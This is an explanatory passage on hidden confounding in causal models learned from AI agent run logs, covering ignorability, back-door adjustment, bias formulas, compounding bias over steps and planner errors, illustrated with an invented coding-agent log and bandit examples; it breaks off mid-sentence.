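# Hidden confounders in causal models learned from agent experience

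## What a causal model fitted to agent trajectories assumes

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded common cause of an action and its outcome. Developers often want to know what would happen if an AI agent behaved differently, such as whether it would finish more tasks if it wrote a test first or asked for help sooner. One way to find out is to fit a causal model to logs of the agent's runs and compute the effect of the change. This works only if the logs record everything that influenced both what the agent did and how the run turned out. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this condition since the 1970s, mostly for medical treatments and social programmes, and most of their results carry over to agents.

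### Trajectories and structural causal models

A *trajectory* is the record of one run of an agent. It lists the observations and actions in order, O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, …, Aₙ, followed by the final outcome Y. The *behaviour policy* is the rule that produced the actions. For an agent built on a language model, that rule includes the model, its prompt and everything else in its context window, and the person reading the trajectory may know only part of it.

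In an invented log of 10,000 runs, a coding agent tries to fix one bug per run. The variable A is 1 if the agent began by writing a test that reproduces the bug, and 0 if it went straight to editing the code. Y is 1 if the fix passed the project's test suite. Half the bugs were easy and half were hard. The agent read the repository before acting and tended to write the test when the bug looked hard. The log records A and Y but not what the agent read, so it lacks the bug's difficulty, U.

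| Runs that passed | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first (A = 1) | 900 of 1,000 | 1,600 of 4,000 | 2,500 of 5,000 |
| Edit directly (A = 0) | 3,200 of 4,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 3,500 of 5,000 |

An analyst who has only the log sees only the right-hand column.

A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build one from four parts: background variables, variables inside the model, a function for each variable inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The SCM behind the coding log has three equations, where N₁ and N₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

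- U ← 0 or 1 with equal probability
- A ← 1 if N₁ < 0.2 + 0.6U, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if N₂ < 0.8 + 0.1A − 0.5U, otherwise 0

The graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here U → A, U → Y and A → Y. When the data don't include a variable like U, Bareinboim and colleagues leave it out of the graph and join A and Y with a dashed two-headed arrow.

### Seeing an action and setting it

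An *intervention*, written do(a), sets the action A to the value a regardless of what would normally determine it. In the equations, it replaces the line for A with A ← a and leaves the other lines unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow into A. Econometricians used this operation in the 1940s, and Judea Pearl developed its general theory in the 1990s.

The conditional probability P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the pass rate among runs in which the agent wrote the test. In the coding log it is 0.50, compared with 0.70 for runs in which the agent edited directly. The interventional probability P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is what the pass rate would be if every run began with a test, whether the bug was easy or hard. Under the equations, it is 0.65, compared with 0.55 for do(A = 0). Writing the test first therefore raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, even though the runs with a test have a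 pass rate 20 points lower in the log.

Both kinds of number are useful, but for different purposes. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, imagines an insurer and an epidemiologist with the same data on red wine and heart attacks. To set a price, the insurer needs the heart attack rate among people who choose to drink a glass a day, even if the wine does nothing and social class explains the pattern. To decide whether to encourage people to drink wine, the epidemiologist needs the rate among people assigned to drink it. Similarly, a team can use the rates in its log to predict which runs will fail, but to decide whether to make every run start with a test, it needs the failure rate among runs assigned to start with one.

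### Causal sufficiency and ignorability

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) notes that "confounder", "common cause" and "confounding" have vague and varying meanings across the literature. This does some harm, because two different assumptions are both called "no hidden confounders".

A set of variables is *causally sufficient* if every common cause of two variables in the set is also in the set. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, first published in 1993, devotes one chapter to searching for causal graphs when sufficiency holds and the next to searching when it does not. Many methods that learn a graph from data assume sufficiency because they rely on the causal Markov assumption, that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its immediate causes. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states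 the Markov assumption only for sets with no hidden common causes. If X and Y are correlated, X may cause Y or Y may cause X, but without sufficiency an unobserved L may also cause both, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out.

*Ignorability* concerns one action and one outcome. Write Y(a) for the outcome a run would have had if the agent had taken action a. Every run has both a Y(0) and a Y(1), and the log shows only one of them. Ignorability given recorded variables X is the assumption

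Y(a) ⊥ A | X, for every action a,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, among runs that look the same in the log, the action the agent took carries no further information about how the run would have gone under either action. Donald Rubin wrote about ignorable assignment in 1978. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, then defined a stronger form, "strongly ignorable" assignment, which also requires that every unit had some chance of each treatment.

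Ignorability fails in the coding log. Of the runs where the agent wrote a test, 40 per cent would have passed if it had skipped the test, compared with 70 per cent of the runs where it did skip it. The two groups differed before the agent did anything. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) describes a medical equivalent, in which doctors pick sicker patients for treatment, so the patients they pick tend to do worse whichever treatment they then get. Conditioning on a measure of sickness can restore ignorability, provided that nothing else related to the outcome influenced the doctors' choice.

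Ignorability can hold even when causal sufficiency fails. Suppose that the agent's harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools, uses only the length of the bug report, X, to decide whether to write a test, A. Messy code, L, makes bug reports longer and bugs harder to fix, but the log doesn't record L. The arrows are X → A, X → Y, A → Y, L → X and L → Y. The set {X, A, Y} is not causally sufficient, because L is a common cause of X and Y. But among reports of equal length, A is independent of L, so ignorability given X holds and an analyst can compute the effect of A on Y. A graph-learning method that assumed sufficiency would give a wrong result on the same log, because it would treat the whole direct link between X and Y as causal. The effect of report length on the outcome can't be computed from this log either.

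If sufficiency holds, conditioning on the direct causes of A always gives ignorability. A weaker assumption is therefore often enough to estimate one effect, but learning the whole graph usually requires sufficiency.

### Actions in sequence

A trajectory contains many actions, and each one needs the assumption. Let Hₜ be the recorded history just before action t, that is, the observations O₁ to Oₜ and the actions A₁ to Aₜ₋₁. *Sequential ignorability*, which James Robins developed for treatments that change over time in work beginning in 1986, is the assumption that

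(Oₜ₊₁(a), …, Oₙ(a), Y(a)) ⊥ Aₜ | Hₜ, for every step t,

where a is any sequence of actions that agrees with the history so far. In words, at every step, given the recorded history, the agent's next action carries no further information about what would have followed under any course of action.

The companion assumption is *positivity*:

P(Aₜ = a | Hₜ = h) > 0

for every history h that can arise and every action a under comparison. If the agent had written a test for every hard bug, the log would contain no hard bug without one, and any estimate for that case would be extrapolation. Long runs strain positivity even when it holds on paper. If an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices and each goes either way with probability one half, a given sequence of choices turns up about once in a million runs.

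Whether sequential ignorability is believable depends on who chose the actions and what the log recorded. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own exploration satisfies the condition automatically, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. They contrast an injured athlete, who knows about the injury, with a coach, who sees only that the athlete shot less and scored less. Their argument relies on a lemma that P(Y | A = a) and P(Y | do(a)) are equal once one conditions on all the direct causes of the action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition also holds in data from any policy that the experimenter imposes and that uses only recorded inputs. Someone analysing a log of agent runs can apply these results only if the log contains every input that affected the agent's choices. If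 it leaves out the files the agent opened, the analyst, like the coach, is missing information that influenced the actions.

### The back-door adjustment formula

If ignorability and positivity hold given X, the log is enough to compute the effect. The derivation has four steps.

1. P(Y = y | do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y), by the definition of Y(a).
2. This equals Σₓ P(Y(a) = y | X = x) P(X = x), by the law of total probability.
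3. This equals Σₓ P(Y(a) = y | A = a, X = x) P(X = x), **by ignorability**. Positivity ensures that there are runs with A = a at each x.
4. This equals Σₓ P(Y = y | A = a, X = x) P(X = x), because in runs where the agent took action a, the recorded outcome is Y(a).

A hidden confounder causes error at step 3, which treats the runs in which the agent took action a as stand-ins for the similar-looking runs in which it did not. Step 4 also requires that one unit's outcome not depend on another unit's treatment, a condition Rosenbaum and Rubin make explicit. Agent runs that share a repository or a memory store could violate this condition.

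The last line is the *back-door adjustment formula*. Pearl also gave a way to check from a graph whether X is a suitable set. X must contain no effect of A, and it must block every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A. A variable in X blocks a path that runs through it, unless the two arrows next to it on the path both point into that variable. A variable where two arrows meet this way blocks the path unless X contains it or one of its effects. In the bug-report graph, the two paths to block are A ← X → Y and A ← X ← L → Y, and X blocks both.

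If the coding log had recorded difficulty, the formula would give the correct answer for do(A = 1), which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The raw pass rate uses the same two rates with different weights, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, because only a fifth of the runs that began with a test were on easy bugs.

For a sequence of actions, the same reasoning applies step by step. An equivalent method reweights each run. At each step, it divides the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the behaviour policy took it, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. Much of *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would do, uses one of these two methods. Neither can detect when ignorability fails. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients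 and another to everyone else, the data omit age, and none of the oldest patients recover. Both methods estimate a recovery rate of 0 for the first treatment, although 40 per cent of patients would recover if everyone received it.

### Why more runs do not help

Suppose that a second analyst explains the coding log with no hidden difficulty at all:

- A ← 1 if N₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if N₂ < 0.7 − 0.2A, otherwise 0

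This SCM and the original one imply the same observed distribution: 25 per cent of runs have a test and pass, 25 per cent have a test and fail, 35 per cent have no test and pass, and 15 per cent have no test and fail. Writing the test first raises the pass rate by 10 points in the original SCM but lowers it by 20 points in this one. More runs would make the four percentages more precise, but both models would still fit them perfectly. The effect is *non-identifiable*, meaning the observed distribution does not determine it.

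Many other models also fit the log. Y(1) is unobserved in half of the runs and Y(0) in the other half, so the average of Y(1) could be from 0.25 to 0.75 and the average of Y(0) from 0.35 to 0.85. For every average effect between −60 and +40 percentage points, some SCM with that effect reproduces the log.

Hidden confounding can remain a problem even when the state of the environment is recorded at each step. Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that when hidden confounding is possible, for any SCM of this form there is another with the same graph and the same observed transitions and rewards, but different ones under intervention. Their example is a shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock. In one model,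 an unrecorded operating error affects both the decision and the profit. In the other, profit depends only on chance. In the records from both models, the shop makes a profit on 10 per cent of days, whatever the stock level and whatever the manager does. Yet in the first model some policy would raise this to 82 per cent, while in the second no policy would change it.

Gaps in the data impose a separate limit. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove that if two models fit the observational data equally well but disagree about the result of an intervention, any method using only that data has a worst-case error of at least half their disagreement. A larger sample does not remove the disagreement when it concerns situations that never occur in the data. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures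 of digits in which ink colour tracked the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures, but when a single digit was edited, they disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes in 26 per cent of cases. This is closer to a failure of positivity than of ignorability, and an analyst can look for it by checking which combinations of situation and action are missing from the log. The same check would find nothing wrong with the coding log, which has 5,000 runs of each action.

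## How a hidden common cause biases an estimated effect

In the invented coding log, the raw comparison gives an estimated effect of −20 percentage points for writing a test first, but the true effect is +10. The bias is −30 points, and it comes entirely from the larger share of hard bugs among the runs with a test.

The same bias can occur in production systems. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a router, a program that chooses which language model answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model can look worse in the logs because its queries were harder. They also identify query difficulty as a confounder in the logs of tool-using agents.

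### The bias formula

In the coding log, the pass rate for any combination of action and difficulty is 0.8 + 0.1A − 0.5U, where U is 1 for a hard bug. Averaging over the bugs in each group gives the numbers that an analyst sees:

1. With a test, 80 per cent of the bugs are hard, so the pass rate is 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50.
2. Without a test, 20 per cent are hard, so the pass rate is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70.
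3. The difference is 0.1 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.20.

The first term in step 3 is the true effect and the second is the bias. For any hidden variable with two values, let

γ = E(Y | A = a, U = 1) − E(Y | A = a, U = 0)

δ = P(U = 1 | A = 1) − P(U = 1 | A = 0)

so that γ is the difference in outcome between the two values of U when the action is the same, and δ is the difference in how common U = 1 is between the two groups. Then

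**bias = γδ**,

which here is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30.

VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, show that this product is exact if ignorability holds given U and the recorded variables, and if γ and δ are each the same at every value of the recorded variables. γ must also be the same under both actions. The formula does not depend on which statistical method produced the estimate, and γ does not have to be a causal effect. For example, suppose hard bugs are mostly in old repositories, and the repository's age, not the bug's difficulty, lowers the pass rate. The product is still correct if conditioning on difficulty and the recorded variables would have removed the confounding.

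δ is the share of hard bugs among runs with a test minus the share among runs without one. It is easy to confuse with the difference between how often the agent wrote a test for hard bugs and for easy bugs. Both differences equal 0.6 in the coding log, but only because half the bugs were hard. If only a fifth had been hard and the agent had behaved the same way, hard bugs would have made up 50 per cent of the runs with a test and 6 per cent of the runs without one. δ would then have been 0.44, and the bias −0.5 × 0.44 = −0.22.

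Versions of the formula exist for hidden variables with more than two values. For a linear regression, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the bias as U's coefficient multiplied by the difference in average U that remains between the groups after adjusting for the recorded variables. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) notes that omitting a variable causes no bias if either factor is zero. For example, an agent might write tests far more often in one programming language than in another, but leaving out the language causes no bias if it doesn't affect whether fixes pass.

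The simple product fails when the action works better for some values of U than for others. Suppose that writing a test raised the pass rate on hard bugs from 0.3 to 0.6 rather than to 0.4. The true average effect would be +0.20 and the log would show 0.66 against 0.70, so the bias would be −0.24. But γ would now be −0.3 with a test and −0.5 without, and neither value multiplied by 0.6 gives −0.24. VanderWeele and Arah's general formula handles this by treating each group separately. With a two-valued U and no recorded variables, it is

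bias = γ₁[P(U = 1 | A = 1) − P(U = 1)] − γ₀[P(U = 1 | A = 0) − P(U = 1)],

where γ₁ and γ₀ are the values of γ with and without the action. This gives (−0.3 × 0.3) − (−0.5 × −0.3) = −0.24, as it should. A single product, γ₀δ = −0.30, is still exact for a narrower quantity, the average effect on those runs in which the agent did write a test. That effect would be +0.26, because most of those runs were on hard bugs.

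### Predicting the direction of the bias

An analyst who doesn't know the sizes of γ and δ may still know their signs. Hard bugs make the agent more likely to write a test (positive) and less likely to pass (negative), so the bias is negative and the test's effect, as estimated from the log, is too low. If the agent had written tests only for bugs that looked easy, both signs would have been negative and the estimate would have been too high.

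*Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, gives an arrow a positive sign only if raising the cause never lowers the effect, whatever the values of the effect's other causes. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, and a path has no sign if any of its arrows lacks one. If an agent writes tests for moderately hard bugs but gives up on very hard ones, the arrow from difficulty to action has no sign, so the rule cannot give a sign to any path that includes it.

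Hidden confounders can also bias an estimate in opposite directions. For example, the agent may write a test more often when it has much of its token budget left, and a large remaining budget may also make a fix more likely. Leaving out the budget would then bias the estimated effect of writing a test upward, while leaving out difficulty would bias it downward. An analyst would need to know the sizes of both biases to tell which was larger.

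When the direction of the bias is clear, the estimate gives a one-sided limit on the true effect. If a team is confident that hidden confounding can only have lowered its estimate of +0.05, then the true effect is at least +0.05 and the case for the action stands. In the coding log, where the estimate is −0.20, a downward bias means only that the true effect is at least −0.20, so we still can't tell whether the test helps.

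### What adjusting for a recorded variable does

Analysts usually try to deal with confounding by adjusting for whatever variables the log contains. Whether this helps depends on how much of the difference in U remains among runs with the same recorded value. The table shows what adjusting for each of four invented variables would do if the coding log also contained it.

| Variable adjusted for | Remaining δ | Bias | Estimated effect |
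|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Agent's difficulty rating, which alone drives its choice | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Reviewer's difficulty label, right for 80% of bugs | 0.44 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| Faults in the test server | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Randomly assigned prompt that recommends tests | 0.66 | −0.33 | −0.23 |

Adjusting for the agent's own rating removes the bias even if the rating is sometimes wrong. Difficulty affects the choice only through the rating, so among bugs with the same rating the choice is unrelated to difficulty. The agent never saw the reviewer's label, so adjusting for that label removes only about a quarter of the bias, even though it is right four times out of five. Among the bugs that the reviewer labelled hard, 94 per cent of those with a test really were hard, compared with 50 per cent of those without. A plausible measure of the confounder in the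 log is therefore weak evidence that the confounding has been removed.

Server faults lower the pass rate by the same amount in every kind of run, but they are unrelated to difficulty or the agent's choice. Adjusting for them can make an estimate more precise but does not change its bias.

The last row is surprising. Suppose a coin flip gave half the runs a prompt recommending tests. With the prompt, the agent tested 95 per cent of hard bugs and 35 per cent of easy ones. Without it, the agent tested 65 per cent and 5 per cent, so the overall rates were still 80 and 20 per cent. The prompt affects the outcome only through the action, which makes it an *instrumental variable*. Across the whole log, some of the variation in the agent's choices comes from the coin flip and does not bias the estimate. Comparing only runs with the same prompt removes that variation, so difficulty accounts for a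 larger share of what remains.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives the size of the increase for linear models. Scale every variable to have variance 1, and let c be the correlation between the instrument and the action. Holding the instrument fixed reduces the variance of the action from 1 to 1 − c². The covariance between the action and U does not change, because the instrument is unrelated to U. The bias is proportional to the covariance divided by the variance, so adjusting multiplies it by

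1 / (1 − c²).

In the coding log, c is 0.3, so the factor is 1.10 and the bias goes from −0.30 to −0.33. If c were 0.8, the bias would nearly triple from −0.30.

*Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) extends this result to a wide class of non-linear models in which the effects run in consistent directions, but also finds cases where adjusting for an instrument does not amplify the bias. Pearl gives non-linear examples in which this adjustment reduces the bias and others in which it creates bias where there was none.

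Few variables in an agent's log will be perfect instruments, but many come close, affecting the agent's choice a great deal and the outcome only slightly. These variables are confounders, but adjusting for them can still increase bias if a stronger confounder remains hidden. In one simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for such a variable made the bias about 65 per cent larger, even though it blocked a real confounding path. Pearl concludes that analysts should rank variables by their importance to the outcome, and criticises the common advice to collect whatever best predicts the treatment. Off-policy evaluation by reweighting needs a model of the behaviour policy, so analysts may be inclined to include everything that predicts the action. This is sound if the log holds every input to the agent's choice, but otherwise predicting the action more accurately can make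 the estimate worse.

Variables that the action itself affects are even more dangerous, and agent logs contain many of them, such as the number of steps, later tool calls and error messages. Suppose that whether the agent wrote the test had been decided by a coin flip, so that the raw comparison was correct. Suppose also that a run took more than 50 steps if it had a test or the bug was hard. If an analyst looked only at these long runs, those with a test would be half on easy bugs and half on hard ones, and would pass 65 per cent of the time. Those without a test would all be on hard bugs and would pass 30 per cent of the time. The test would appear to add 35 percentage points instead of 10.

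### How the bias compounds over a run

An agent usually makes many choices in a run, and if the same hidden variable influences all of them, a small bias at each step can become a very large one. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example that has no states. The hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays fixed throughout the run. The agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each of T steps, but its choices have no effect, and the outcome at the end is Y = U. Every sequence of actions therefore has a true success rate of one half.

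U does affect what the agent chooses:

P(Aₜ = 1 | U = 1) = √Γ / (1 + √Γ)

P(Aₜ = 1 | U = 0) = 1 / (1 + √Γ)

Given U, the choices at different steps are independent. Γ is the odds of choosing 1 when U is 1, divided by the odds of choosing 1 when U is 0. With Γ = 2, the agent chooses 1 with probability 0.59 when U is 1 and 0.41 when U is 0, a difference that would be hard to notice in any single decision.

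If there is only one step, runs with action 1 succeed 59 per cent of the time and runs with action 0 succeed 41 per cent of the time. With ten steps, the calculation for an agent that always chooses 1 is:

1. The probability of ten 1s and a success is ½ × 0.586¹⁰, or about 2,379 in a million.
2. The probability of ten 1s and a failure is ½ × 0.414¹⁰, or about 74 in a million.
3. The first is 32 times the second, so among runs with ten 1s the success rate is 32/33, or 97 per cent.

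By symmetry, runs with ten 0s succeed 1/33 of the time, or about 3 per cent. Adjusting step by step for the recorded history gives the same figures, and so does reweighting, because the history contains only the earlier actions. Even an unlimited number of runs would not change these figures.

Choosing 1 multiplies the odds that U is 1 by √Γ, so choosing it T times multiplies them by Γ^(T/2). The apparent success rate of always choosing 1 is 2/3 after two steps, 4/5 after four and 1,024/1,025 after twenty. The rate rises because each action adds evidence about the task, but the estimate wrongly includes this rise as an effect of the actions.

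The confounding in the coding log is much stronger than in this example. The odds of a test are 4 to 1 on a hard bug and 1 to 4 on an easy one, so Γ is 16. If the agent made three such choices in a run, independently given the difficulty, 64 of every 65 runs in which it always chose the test-like option would be on hard bugs. Comparing "always check" with "never check" would then be almost exactly the same as comparing hard bugs with easy ones.

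How errors grow also depends on whether the hidden variable persists. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) distinguish confounders that take a fresh value at each step, such as an accident in the middle of a treatment, from confounders with memory. They study total reward over H steps, with at most 1 unit of reward per step. For fresh confounders with Γ = 1 + ε, where ε is small, they prove that even unlimited data leaves a worst-case error at least proportional to εH. The error of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates future reward by working backwards from the last step, is at most proportional to εH².

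Confounders with memory can make that method fail even when Γ = 1, meaning the hidden variable did not influence the logged actions. Kausik and colleagues construct a case in which the true value grows in proportion to H while the method's estimate grows no faster than log H. The method uses only the current state, so it misses information about the hidden variable that is found only in the earlier history. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, rule out hidden confounders that respond to past actions, because allowing for them without restriction could require being "exponentially conservative".

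Task difficulty is set before the run starts and does not change. This persistence makes the bias compound, but it can also make the hidden variable recoverable. If the environment responds differently under different values of U, the value can be inferred from a long enough run. Kausik and colleagues use this to sort trajectories into groups, estimate a policy's value in each group and average the results. They prove that the method works when runs are long and the groups behave differently enough, and they test it on simulated sepsis patients whose diabetes status they had hidden. Such a method cannot recover the hidden variable from a log with only one action and one outcome per run, like the coding log.

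### What a planner does with a biased model

A team may want a causal model so that a planner can use it to choose the best actions. A planner using the coding log would choose direct editing every time and predict a pass rate of 70 per cent. The actual rate would be 55 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if the agent always wrote a test. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes this as a general risk of learning from logged data, because a method may attribute differences to actions when hidden common causes produced them.

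Searching over long sequences makes the problem worse, because the planner picks the sequence with the highest estimate, and some estimates are high because of the bias. In the ten-step example, all 1,024 possible sequences are equally good. The planner would choose ten 1s, predict success 97 per cent of the time and succeed 50 per cent of the time.

The planner could also choose a harmful sequence. If each choice of 1 in the example had a 2 per cent chance of ruining a run that would otherwise have succeeded, ten 1s would succeed 41 per cent of the time and ten 0s would still succeed 50 per cent of the time. In the log, though, ten 1s would appear to succeed 79 per cent of the time, more often than any other sequence, and ten 0s only 3 per cent. The planner would therefore pick ten 1s, the worst sequence available. Namkoong and colleagues warn that this kind of confounding can lead to selecting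 a poorly performing policy.

A variable recorded in the log can still be a hidden confounder if the model leaves it out. Developers often train models to predict only part of what an agent observes, which saves computation. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) show that the observations such a model leaves out can confound it and lead to incorrect planning. Even if a log recorded every file that the coding agent read, a model trained only on the agent's actions and test results would still have the bias of the coding log.

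Planners also exploit prediction errors that arise outside a model's training data, and these errors need different remedies from confounding. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that searches a learned model of the robot's surroundings. Implausible actions take the model outside its training data, where wrong predictions can make a bad action look good. The planner therefore samples actions close to those of the robot's existing policy, and the training data include extra play sessions that cover a wider range of actions. Another common precaution is pessimism, which means ranking policies by a cautious lower estimate of their value, so that a policy is marked down when there is little data on it. Liao and colleagues combine pessimism with corrections for confounding. Pessimism alone would not change the decision in the coding log, because each action has 5,000 runs and the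 lower ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.49 with a test and 0.69 without.

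## Finding what influenced the actions but was not recorded

An analyst who suspects hidden confounding often doesn't know what the hidden variable is. When people chose the actions, the search for it has no natural end, because a doctor's decision can depend on anything the doctor noticed. A software agent takes in a limited set of inputs, and its developers can list them. The search can then take the form of an audit:

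1. List everything that the behaviour policy could see or remember when it chose the action.
2. Strike out whatever the causal model also receives.
3. Ask whether anything left also affects the outcome, or reflects something that does.

The audit works because a common cause can influence the agent's choice only through something the agent takes in. The coding agent had no direct measurement of a bug's difficulty, but it read files that showed signs of it. An analyst who had never thought about difficulty could still find the problem by noticing that the log leaves those files out. For the coding log, the audit might look like this:

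| Input to the agent's choice | In the log? | Related to the outcome? | Confounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report and files it read | No | Yes, they reflect how hard the bug is | Yes |
| System prompt and token budget | No | Yes, but they are the same in every run | No |
| Random numbers used to sample the choice | No | No | No |

The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, influences everything the agent does, but it can't explain why only some runs had a test, because it is the same in every run. The random numbers differ between runs but are unrelated to the bug.

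### When an agent learns from its own runs

Schulte and Poupart say that an agent exploring on its own has access to everything that led to its choices. If they are right, there is no need to audit its data for unrecorded influences on its actions. Their general condition is *observation-equivalence*, which means that the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned use the same observations.

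An agent can also store its runs and train later policies on them without hidden confounding, provided that those policies use the same observations. Data from other people can meet this condition too. The first phase of training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used records of games between Go masters, and those records show the whole board, as the players saw it. The condition fails if a car learns from human drivers who responded to the tail light of the car in front, but the data contain only the cars' speeds and positions.

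The argument applies to predictions of what an action would do, but not to hindsight questions, such as whether a run that failed with a test would have passed without one. Schulte and Poupart find that answering such questions requires a causal model even when the agent learns from its own experience.

The reasoning is sound within that scope, but its premise concerns what information is available rather than who was acting. An agent learning from its own runs can still lack something that influenced its choices, because its model receives less information than its policy did, because it doesn't know why it acts as it does, or because its memory of a run is incomplete.

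### A model with fewer inputs than the policy

Rezende and colleagues describe an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability one half. It can hug the bear or run away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. An agent that hugged every bear would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average.

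The agent plans with a model that predicts the reward from the sequence of actions alone, but the training data come from past visits when the agent could see the bear. If it hugged 95 per cent of the teddies and 5 per cent of the grizzlies, then 95 per cent of its hugs went to teddies, and the average reward for a hug was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925. The model would predict about 0.925 for "visit the forest, then hug". If the agent had never made a mistake, the prediction would be 1.

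All of these data come from the agent's own experience, and the agent saw everything relevant at the time. The audit still reveals the problem because the bear is on the list of the policy's observations but is missing from the model's inputs.

The error matters once the agent has an alternative to the forest. Rezende and colleagues add the option of staying at home for a reward of 0.6. The best behaviour in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, earns only 0.5, so the agent should stay at home. In their experiments, a planner that searched ahead with the faulty model consistently chose the forest.

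They also generated 500 random policies and worked out what a model trained on data from each would predict. The better the policy that produced the data, the more the faulty model overestimated what a planner could achieve. This is a problem for anyone who studies capable agents, because when an agent responds well to what it sees, its actions carry more information about those observations.

One remedy is to collect data with a policy that ignores the bear, but in a complex environment such a policy would need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model an additional input z, taken from the agent's internal computation. They choose z so that what the agent sees can influence the action only through z. A simple choice is the *intended action*, which is the action the agent chose before an exploration rule occasionally replaced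 it with a random one.

Suppose that the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. The model then learns that:

- the agent intends to hug half of the time;
- a hug earns 1 when the agent intended it and −0.5 when it did not;
- running away always earns 0.

The prediction for hugging every bear is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is correct. The model can also predict the result of always doing what the agent intended, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Both predictions are below 0.6, so the planner stays at home. Without the random replacements, the agent would never hug a bear that it intended to run from, and positivity would fail.

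Another choice for z is the set of probabilities the policy gives to the possible actions. Rezende and colleagues used these in a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right. The corrected model produced food in about half of its simulated walks, as it should, while the uncorrected model produced it too often. The agent's full internal state would also work, but it is much harder to predict. For any choice of z, the correction makes predictions robust to changes in the policy, but not to other changes in the environment.

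The same repair would work on the coding log. The agent's probability of writing a test, which statisticians call the *propensity score*, was 0.8 for a hard bug and 0.2 for an easy one. If the log had stored this score for each run, an analyst could have compared runs with the same score and found the true effect of +10 points without knowing why the scores differed.

The right probability is hard to obtain for an agent built on a language model, because these agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. Once the agent has written that the bug looks hard and a test should come first, the probability of a test is close to 1, and hardly any runs with the same probability lack a test. The analyst needs the probability from before the reasoning began, and can estimate it by restarting the agent many times from that point.

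### An agent that does not know its own reasons

A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payouts it doesn't know. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine one in a dishonest casino with two slot machines. A gambler's preferred machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. The machines detect both conditions and adjust the odds. The four situations below are equally common.

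| Gambler | Lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning at the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | Steady | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their preference win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent, which inspectors check by recruiting gamblers and assigning each to a machine at random. These gamblers win on machine 1 with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and the same is true of machine 2. The casino therefore passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

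A gambler who learned from their own play on the casino floor would conclude that each machine pays 15 per cent, but neither machine pays that when someone assigns players to it. The gambler doesn't know what caused their own choices, so Schulte and Poupart's assumption that an agent is "transparent to itself" is false here.

The inspectors' estimates are unbiased. It really makes no difference, on average, which machine a gambler is sent to. But a gambler can do better than the average by taking the preference into account. Let q be the chance of winning on machine 1 for gamblers who prefer machine 2. Half of the gamblers prefer each machine, so the inspectors' figure is an average over the two groups:

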